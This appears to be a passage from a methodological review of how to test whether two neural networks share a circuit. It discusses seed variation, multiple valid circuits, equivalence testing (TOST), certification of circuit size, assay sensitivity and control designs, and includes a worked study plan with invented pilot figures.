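All five models use a head in layer 8, and four of them also use one in layer 10, but only one of the ten pairs of models shares a head. If head numbers within a layer were random, the ten pairs would share an average of 1.3 heads in total, so the overlap is about what chance predicts. The models resemble each other in which layers they use, and counting shared heads would miss this.

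Bali and colleagues instead matched heads by what they do. They flattened each head's attention pattern, the table of how much each token attends to each earlier one, into a vector and matched heads by cosine similarity. This avoids the numbering problem, but an attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, not what it writes. A close match is also easier to find in layers whose heads are alike. In their study, heads within a layer were most alike in the early and late layers, which were also the most stable between seeds. Part of that stability may therefore arise only because any head in the layer would have matched well.

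The results also show that agreement between seeds depends partly on how the models are trained. Switching to AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable across seeds and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

### One model can yield many circuits

Repeated circuit searches on the same model can find different components. *Induction Meets Biology* searched each of two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, five times. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any ESM-3 circuit, 83% appeared in at least four of the five. Among neurons that appeared in any circuit, the share was 36% for ESM-3 and 18% for ESM-C. A team that finds little overlap between two models' neuron-level circuits therefore needs to know how much two searches of one model would overlap before it can attribute the result to a difference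 between the models.

One network can contain many circuits that pass the same test, so a more reliable search would not solve the whole problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The task was exclusive or (XOR), in which the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three units each contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, the units of each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that fitted the activations.

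Interventions did not identify a single explanation of how a network computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues wrote two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where changing the activations had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 placements that matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

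A claim that two models share "the" circuit for a task assumes that each model has only one. If each has dozens, a search can return different circuits from identical models, or matching circuits from models that differ in other ways. It is unclear how far this problem extends to language models because they are too large for anyone to check every circuit. Stricter criteria can reduce the number of circuits that qualify. In each of He and colleagues' five reseeded models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads carried the answer more than 90% of the time.

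Circuits can also vary between models whose components correspond. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained models of the fruit fly's visual system. The models all have the same wiring, based on a map of the fly's neural connections, but training gave each one different connection strengths. The components are named cell types, so Mi1 in one model corresponds to Mi1 in another.

Starting from a core of 21 cell types, Dhawan added one type at a time until at least six of the eight types of motion-detecting cell had roughly the same direction preference as in the full model. The search succeeded within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. All 25 successful sets included Mi1 and 23 included TmY15, but the sets otherwise varied. Silencing the motion detectors' output left 40 models able to reproduce their normal response to at most two of eight test clips, but two models still reproduced six.

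The search adds one type at a time and can miss combinations, so the 25 failures do not prove that those models lack a small circuit. The successes depend on a lenient criterion. When Dhawan also required the size of the response to stay within a factor of two, only two of the six sets checked still passed. Dhawan found no significant difference in task quality between the models where the search succeeded and those where it failed, but this does not establish equal quality, as Dhawan notes.

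The choice of intervention can also change the apparent circuit. To test whether a few connections were enough, Dhawan replaced the signals in all the others. When the replacements were averages over the same moving image, a small set of connections seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5. But only three of those sets contained any path from the eye to the output. The rest could seem sufficient because the averages themselves carried information about the image. When the other signals were set to zero instead, a search that added one connection at a time, up to 60, found no sufficient set in any of the ten models tested. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same kind of replacement in both, and the replacement signals must not carry information about the input.

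### An "equivalence" test with equality as its null

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed a set of formal tests for circuits, including one that they call an equivalence test. It compares a circuit with the model that contains it, not with another model. Let θ be the probability that the circuit scores higher than the full model on a random input. The null hypothesis is

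H₀: |θ − 1/2| < 0.1.

The null hypothesis here is that the circuit and the model are nearly equal, and a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. This is the reverse of TOST, so a small sample makes passing easier. For example, a circuit that beats the full model on only 24% of inputs would still pass about 73% of the time if the test used ten inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real difference.

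None of the four circuits taken from earlier studies of trained transformers passed. The indirect-object circuit beat its model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. These rejections are good evidence that the circuits perform worse than the full models. A pass would have been much weaker evidence that a circuit performs as well as its model.

A second test in the paper has the same weakness. It disables the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. The null hypothesis is that they are unrelated, and a circuit passes if the test fails to reject it. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed with a p-value of 0.67, while two others failed with p-values of 0.01. The measured dependence was 0.001 in all three cases. The measure may not be strictly comparable between tasks, but passing did not require a lower value.

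Reversing the first null would turn it into a real equivalence test:

H₀: |θ − 1/2| ≥ 0.1.

If θ were exactly one-half, about 215 inputs would give 80% power. But θ ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is slightly better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass the test.

Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in a circuit for comparing years with little effect on how well each circuit matched its model. Counting shared connections gives these dispensable connections the same weight as the essential ones.

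### Behavior can be silent about mechanism

He and colleagues constructed two networks of four noisy units that carry an input to the output by different mechanisms. In one, the input passes through every other unit, and in the other it travels along a single path. Two time steps after the input, both networks give each output with exactly the same probability. The information distance D* for input-output trials at that delay is therefore zero, so no amount of this behavioral testing can show which network produced the data. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

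They also prove that every recurrent network of this type has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically at any one chosen delay. An experimenter who records only behavior at that delay cannot tell the two networks apart, but testing a different delay or examining their internals can distinguish them.

Trained networks with equal accuracy can differ inside too. To measure this, He and colleagues used the head-swapping test described earlier, known as an interchange intervention. The two prompts differ only in which name is repeated, and the swap affects a set S of heads at the last token. The share of cases in which the model then prefers the second prompt's answer is μ_S, and the circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of heads in the smallest set that exceeds it:

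M_τ = min{|S| : μ_S > τ}.

At a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the five reseeded models needed two, although all six chose the right name 98.9% to 99.8% of the time. Circuit size also varied among 30 small recurrent networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

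These language-model circuits are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because they include only heads that carry the answer at the last token. They leave out heads that process the names earlier in the sentence, so two models could match on this measure and still differ in how they find the repeated name.

### Certifying that a few heads are enough

The claim M_τ ≤ k means that at least one set of k or fewer heads has a success rate above τ. To establish it, He and colleagues use a running measure of evidence that they call a certificate. For a single set of heads and τ = 0.9, one version compares the hypothesis that the success rate is 0.95 with the hypothesis that it is 0.9. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5.

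If the true rate is 0.9 or less, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20, without the inflated error rate that repeated checking causes in TOST. If the true rate is 0.95, reaching 20 takes about 180 trials.

When there are many candidate sets, the certificate averages their evidence, so one good set can be enough to support the claim. If only one of 470 candidates is good, its evidence must reach 9,400 instead of 20. Because evidence grows exponentially with the number of trials, this raises the number needed on that set to only about 550.

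The number of interventions needed depends mainly on how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold. In one reseeded model, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and certifying that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three succeeded 90.5% of the time, and certifying that three suffice took 93,916.

He and colleagues then applied the method to seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, but every certified set also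 exceeded its threshold on a new sample of prompts.

Researchers more often test candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report the best result. He and colleagues tested this practice on the six GPT-2 models, setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate so that the claim was slightly false. The usual method produced the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. With 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, and picking the best of many candidates favors lucky ones. The certificate produced no false claims in 3,600 attempts.

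### "At most k" in both models

Suppose a team certifies that at most three heads suffice in model A and at most three in model B. One circuit could still have two heads and the other three, and the heads could perform entirely different functions. Raising the upper limit also makes it easier to satisfy. "At most 144 heads suffice" is true of any version of GPT-2 small that can do the task, because the model has only 144 heads.

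To show that two circuits have the same size, the team also needs a lower limit for each model, which means showing that every smaller set is insufficient. As in TOST, this requires no correction for multiple tests, but it takes far more interventions. The table shows how many interventions He and colleagues used, at a threshold of 0.9, for three Qwen models that recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy.

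| Parameters | Circuit size | To show that this many heads suffice | To rule out single heads | To rule out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 132 | 800 | Not needed |
| 3 billion | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

For the smallest and largest models, finding the lower limit took more than a thousand times as many interventions as finding the upper limit. These two models have circuits of the same size, but the model between them has a circuit of a different size. Matching sizes would not show that the circuits work in the same way, since size is only a count.

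### What a threshold hides

Circuit size can also make similar models look different, or very different models look similar. For each of the six GPT-2 models, He et al. published the best success rate among sets of each size drawn from 14 candidate heads. Those rates can be used to work out circuit sizes at other thresholds.

| Model | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.91 | Size at 0.98 |
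|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the size for half the models. The reseeded models then appear to split into two groups, although their best pairs all succeed between 90% and 98% of the time. In one reseeded model, the size at a threshold of 0.95 went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

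At 0.90, GPT-2 small differs from the reseeded models by only one head, but its best pair succeeds 47% of the time, while theirs average 94%. If the reseeded models' rates are normally distributed, 95% of further runs from that recipe should succeed more than about 86% of the time. A single run of OpenAI's recipe cannot establish that recipe's average rate, but seed variation of this size does not explain the gap.

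### Comparing intervention effects within a margin

A better comparison uses the success rates directly. Researchers apply the same kind of intervention to both models, measure the size of the effect in each, and use two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the effects differ by less than a margin δ.

In a comparison of two particular models, the prompts are the replications. Interventions on the best pairs of heads in seeds 49 and 343 succeed on 90.7% and 90.5% of the 2,048 prompt pairs. If the results for the two models are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 1.7 percentage points, which supports equivalence within a margin of two points for prompts of the same kind. As with matched features, the team should choose the heads on separate prompts. It should also check whether the interventions succeed on the same prompts, since each fails on more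 than 9% of the prompt pairs and the failures might not coincide.

In a comparison of two training recipes, each training run is one replication. The standard deviation across the five reseeded models is 0.033 for the best pair and 0.077 for the best single head. If the recipes are equal and their results vary equally between runs, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would need about nine runs per recipe for pairs and about 42 for single heads to reach 80% power.

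*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides another estimate of how much effects vary between runs. In nine Pythia models with 160 million parameters each, the experiment replaced the second occurrence of a repeated name and measured the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The change was positive in all nine runs and ranged from 0.58 to at least 1.35, with an average of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.27. If a second recipe had the same average and spread, an equivalence test with nine runs of each would reach 80% power only with a margin of about 0.39 or more, which is over a third of the average effect. Because the experiment changed the input, it shows which part of the sentence mattered but not which components responded to it. The same power calculation applies to experiments that change the model's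 internals.

Raw scores can have different scales in different models. Dividing each effect by the effect of switching the entire prompt puts the effects on a common scale, as long as that total effect is not close to zero. In six of ten fly models, Dhawan found one behavior so weak that some normalized effects were unreliable.

The intervention must also be able to reveal a difference. With the best six heads, the success rate is at least 99.8% in all six GPT-2 models, so GPT-2 small would pass a test of equivalence to the others. With only the best pair of heads, GPT-2 small clearly differs from them. A team can use a contrast like this to check assay sensitivity. It should report the effects for sets of several sizes, and claim similarity across all those sizes only if every comparison passes its test.

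Even if the best pair of heads had equivalent effects, that would show only that two heads contribute about the same share of the answer in each model. To compare the circuits, the team needs to intervene on each step of the proposed algorithm. For indirect objects, it could swap the information about which name is repeated, before that information reaches the last token, and test separately whether the swap has the same effect in both models.

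## Putting several tests into one claim

A claim that two models share a circuit usually asserts at least three things: that the same kinds of component do the work, that changing those components has the same effect, and that both results hold on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit. Each assertion needs its own score and margin. If Δ_j is the true difference on score j, the combined hypotheses are

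H₀: |Δ_j| ≥ δ_j for at least one j, against H₁: |Δ_j| < δ_j for every j.

The team may make the claim only if every score passes its own TOST. Similarly, a generic drug's AUC and Cmax must both fall within the limits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies similar logic in its checklist for circuits, which counts missing evidence as a failure. A toy explanation of indirect-object identification met most of the checklist's criteria but had no evidence from other seeds.

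### No correction, but less power

Like TOST itself, the combined claim needs no correction for multiple testing, because every test must pass and extra tests cannot make a false claim more likely. Suppose two models differ by exactly the margin on one of three scores and not at all on the other two, whose tests each have 80% power. If the tests are independent and run at the 5% level, the chance of a false claim is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%.

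A true claim also has to pass every test, and it will pass three independent tests with 80% power only 51% of the time (0.8³). FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that a drug that must succeed on two outcomes, each tested with 80% power, will do so 64% of the time, and it suggests about 90% power for each test. Three tests need about 93% power each to give 80% overall, which takes nearly 40% more training runs by the run-count formula.

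The loss is smaller when the scores rise and fall together from run to run, as scores from the same models often do. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024) found in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* that the noisiest outcome largely determines the power. One very noisy score can make the combined claim impossible to establish, however precise the others are.

Combining the scores into a single distance would avoid the loss of power, but it can hide a failure. If nine of ten scores do not differ and the other differs by 0.15, the average difference is 0.015, well inside a margin of 0.10. Boulaguiem and colleagues reject pooled distances for this reason.

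They propose instead raising the level of each test just enough to bring the combined error rate back up to 5%. In one example with two strongly correlated outcomes, the level rises from 5% to about 7.9%. The FDA does not accept such increases when a drug must show a benefit on several outcomes, because they weaken the evidence for each outcome. The adjustment is reasonable if readers will use only the combined claim. But readers of a circuit study will probably also quote the separate results, such as "the causal effects match", so keeping each test at 5% is safer.

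### Searching for a circuit that passes

When any one success is enough, the error rate instead rises with the number of tests. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate circuits for equivalence between two recipes, and the true difference for every candidate equals the margin. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate passes. Berger and Senn contrast this union-intersection case with TOST, and it does need a correction.

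Dividing the 5% level by 20 controls the error rate but requires nearly twice as many runs for the same power. Using fresh data usually takes fewer runs. The team can search for the circuit in its pilot runs, choose one candidate, and test it at the full 5% level in new runs. A claim about recipes requires new models, not just new prompts on the old ones, because the search may have picked a circuit that happens to match in those models.

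Trying several layers, scores or margins is also a search. Researchers who have already seen some of the data can say so and leave those data out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* lists two pairs of models that its researchers had examined before registering their plan, and its headline figures exclude all 99 results from those pairs.

Correcting for multiple tests does not remove every misleading result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity because they had not corrected for thousands of tests. The paper reports a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a correction would probably remove those weak results. But a probe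 trained on the activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. To expose that problem, researchers need to run the same analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism.

### Assay sensitivity

Assay sensitivity, the ability of an experiment to detect a difference, matters most when researchers hope to find no difference. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of an international guideline, explains why. A trial that finds one drug better than another has shown that it can tell them apart, but a finding of equivalence doesn't show this, because two drugs also look alike if neither worked in that trial.

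A study of circuits can fail in the same way. If a team swaps activations at the wrong word, the swap does nothing in either model, so the two effects agree closely. The models also agree if the prompts are so easy that both score 100% whatever the team disables. More prompts or runs would only make the false agreement look more certain.

A common but crude way to test a circuit keeps every outgoing connection from each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under this test, two circuits that differ greatly in quality could both look nearly perfect.

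FDA also warns that researchers have less incentive to run a careful trial when they hope to find equivalence than when they hope to find a difference. Most mistakes hide differences, which gives researchers looking for a difference a strong reason to avoid them. Mistakes that add noise still hurt researchers looking for equivalence, because noise widens the confidence interval, but mistakes that shrink the difference help them.

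Drug researchers can support a trial's assay sensitivity by showing that similar past trials reliably separated effective from ineffective treatments and that the new trial followed the same methods. Few measures of mechanism have such a record, so a study of circuits should include its own controls.

### Two controls

A *negative control* is a comparison between models known to use different mechanisms, and it must fail the equivalence test. The whole interval should lie beyond the margin, because any comparison fails the test when the data are noisy. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* used its linear router as a negative control, but the router's advantage of 0.033 in loss was barely above the margin of 0.03 and came from a single run.

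A *positive control* compares two groups of models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, and it must pass. The true difference is zero, so a failure means the experiment is too noisy, something went wrong, or the team was unlucky. At 80% power, the control will fail by chance alone one time in five.

Papers sometimes use "positive control" and "negative control" the other way round. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying an earlier answer after one cue and recalling a memorized answer after another. In six trained models, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit search and transfer tests then detected the difference. They call this a positive control because the tests should find a difference, but for a claim of sameness it is a negative control because the mechanisms are known to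 differ.

Tests can pass a negative control because the control is too easy. Copying and recall are very different computations, so tests that distinguish them may still miss a subtle difference. The best negative control is a pair that differs by only slightly more than the margin, though such a pair may be hard to build.

Controls also vary between training runs. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit for benchmark questions that leaked into training data, repeated four of its positive controls with three new seeds each. Allowing for differences between those runs slightly widened the interval for its pooled estimate.

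### A complete plan for two model families

Suppose a team wants to claim that model families A and B share a circuit for indirect-object identification. It proposes that some heads detect the repeated name, others pass that signal on, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The team gives each training run three scores:

- **Recovery:** the share of the model's preference for the correct name that remains when only these heads keep their normal activations.
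- **Signal swap:** the effect of swapping only the signal for which name is repeated, as a share of the effect of swapping the whole prompt.
- **New patterns:** the signal-swap score on sentence patterns that the team did not use to find the heads.

The table sets out the plan, with invented pilot figures.

| Element | Decision |
|---|---|
| Population | All models that each family's recipe could produce at 160 million parameters, tested on a fixed list of sentence patterns |
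| Estimands | The difference between the families' average scores, separately for each of the three scores |
| Unit | One training run |
| Margin | 0.10 for each score, because a larger difference would force the team to redevelop for B an edit that works on A |
| Minimum effect | An average signal swap above 0.60 in each family, since two absent effects would also match |
| Pilot | Five runs per family, with standard deviations of 0.03 for recovery, 0.04 for signal swap and 0.05 for new patterns |
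| Run count | 11 new runs per family |
| Positive control | The 11 new runs of A against 11 more runs of A |
| Negative control | The 11 new runs of A against the five pilot models from A, fine-tuned to copy the first name in the sentence |
| Analysis | A TOST at the 5% level for each score, all of which must pass, and ordinary tests of no difference at 5% divided by three |

The pilot variances may be too low, so the team multiplies them by 1.74, the upper 80% bound for five runs per family. If the families are equal, 11 runs then give about 92% power for new patterns and about 99% or more for the other two scores. All three tests pass together about 90% of the time. The positive control also passes about 90% of the time, so the control and the main comparison both succeed about 82% of the time. A true difference of 0.03 on new patterns would lower the power of that test to 77%.

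In the negative control, copying the first name gives the right answer only when that name occurs once. When the first name is repeated, the fine-tuned models should answer incorrectly, so those sentences show whether the fine-tuning worked. The team then compares the circuits on sentences where both procedures give the right answer, to test whether the scores detect the difference in mechanism when the answers match.

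Both controls use only models from family A, so the team can run them before scoring any final model from B. If a score can't separate the fine-tuned models from the others, the team can replace that score then and train new runs for the final test.

The ordinary tests need a correction because a difference on any one score is enough to say that the families differ. The plan fixes the wording for each outcome in advance:

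| Outcome | Result | What the team may write |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | All three 90% intervals are within ±0.10, and no corrected test finds a difference | "At 160 million parameters, the families' averages differ by less than 0.10 on all three circuit scores." |
| Different, but within the margin | All three intervals are within ±0.10, and a corrected test finds a difference | The same sentence, followed by "They do differ slightly in signal swap", with the interval |
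| Different | A corrected test finds a difference in a score whose interval is not within ±0.10 | "The families differ in signal swap", with the interval |
| Undecided | Any other result | "These runs do not settle whether the families share the circuit." |

The first two outcomes also require the minimum effect and both controls. If any of these fails, the result is undecided. A finding of difference does not need the negative control, because finding a difference already shows that the experiment can detect one. The team may also claim that the difference exceeds the margin, but only if the whole corrected interval lies beyond 0.10.

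Precise experiments often detect differences that fall within the equivalence margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, six of the ten pairs of router designs that passed the equivalence test on loss also differed detectably.

The permitted sentence names one size because the team tested only one. A claim about the families at three sizes would need nine equivalence statements instead of three, and new runs at each size.

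### When kinds of evidence disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that comparing circuits' connections and testing the effects of those connections led to conflicting conclusions. They compared circuits within one model at a time, but the same conflict can arise between models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, with tokens drawn from four frequency ranges, from rarer to very common, and from a mixture. They ran three searches per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

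In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range shared an average of 38.5% of the connections found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges. The gap was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.0, so token frequency did affect which connections the search selected. But this effect was much smaller than the disagreement between repeated searches in the same range.

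Interventions suggested that the computation was largely the same across the five conditions. The researchers started with the connections common to all five and added those that the search had found in only one condition. Depending on the model, these additions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the condition they came from. That condition's remaining advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy, which was statistically significant when the researchers replaced the other activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with averages.

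Replacing the activations with zeros reduced the advantage to at most 1.2 points. The researchers treat this as evidence that the advantage came from the method of replacement. However, zeros also brought the larger models close to chance accuracy, where any difference would be small, so the test had little assay sensitivity (the ability to detect a real difference).

Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer. In the largest model, circuits from rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common tokens, while circuits from common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for common tokens had fewer connections. The asymmetry did not appear in a second task, matching verbs to their subjects.

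They conclude that the different circuits implement the same computation. The interventions make that plausible, but they did not set an equivalence margin. They report 80% power to detect advantages of 1.3 to 2.6 points. This is the power approach, and it does not establish that any advantage is smaller than that. A claim that the circuits are interchangeable within 10 points would fail for the largest model because of its 20-point asymmetry.

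A report on such results should give each finding separately: the selected connections differ, connections found in one condition help the others almost as much, and some complete circuits transfer poorly in one direction. Averaging these findings into a single similarity score, or dropping the comparison of connections after seeing it fail, would hide the conflict.

A team can plan for conflicting test results by ranking its statements in advance. It tests them in order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The FDA lists this fixed-sequence method among the ways to control false positives. Suppose the team ranks causal effects first, new inputs second and matching components last. If only the component test fails, the team can still claim equivalent effects, but not a shared circuit.
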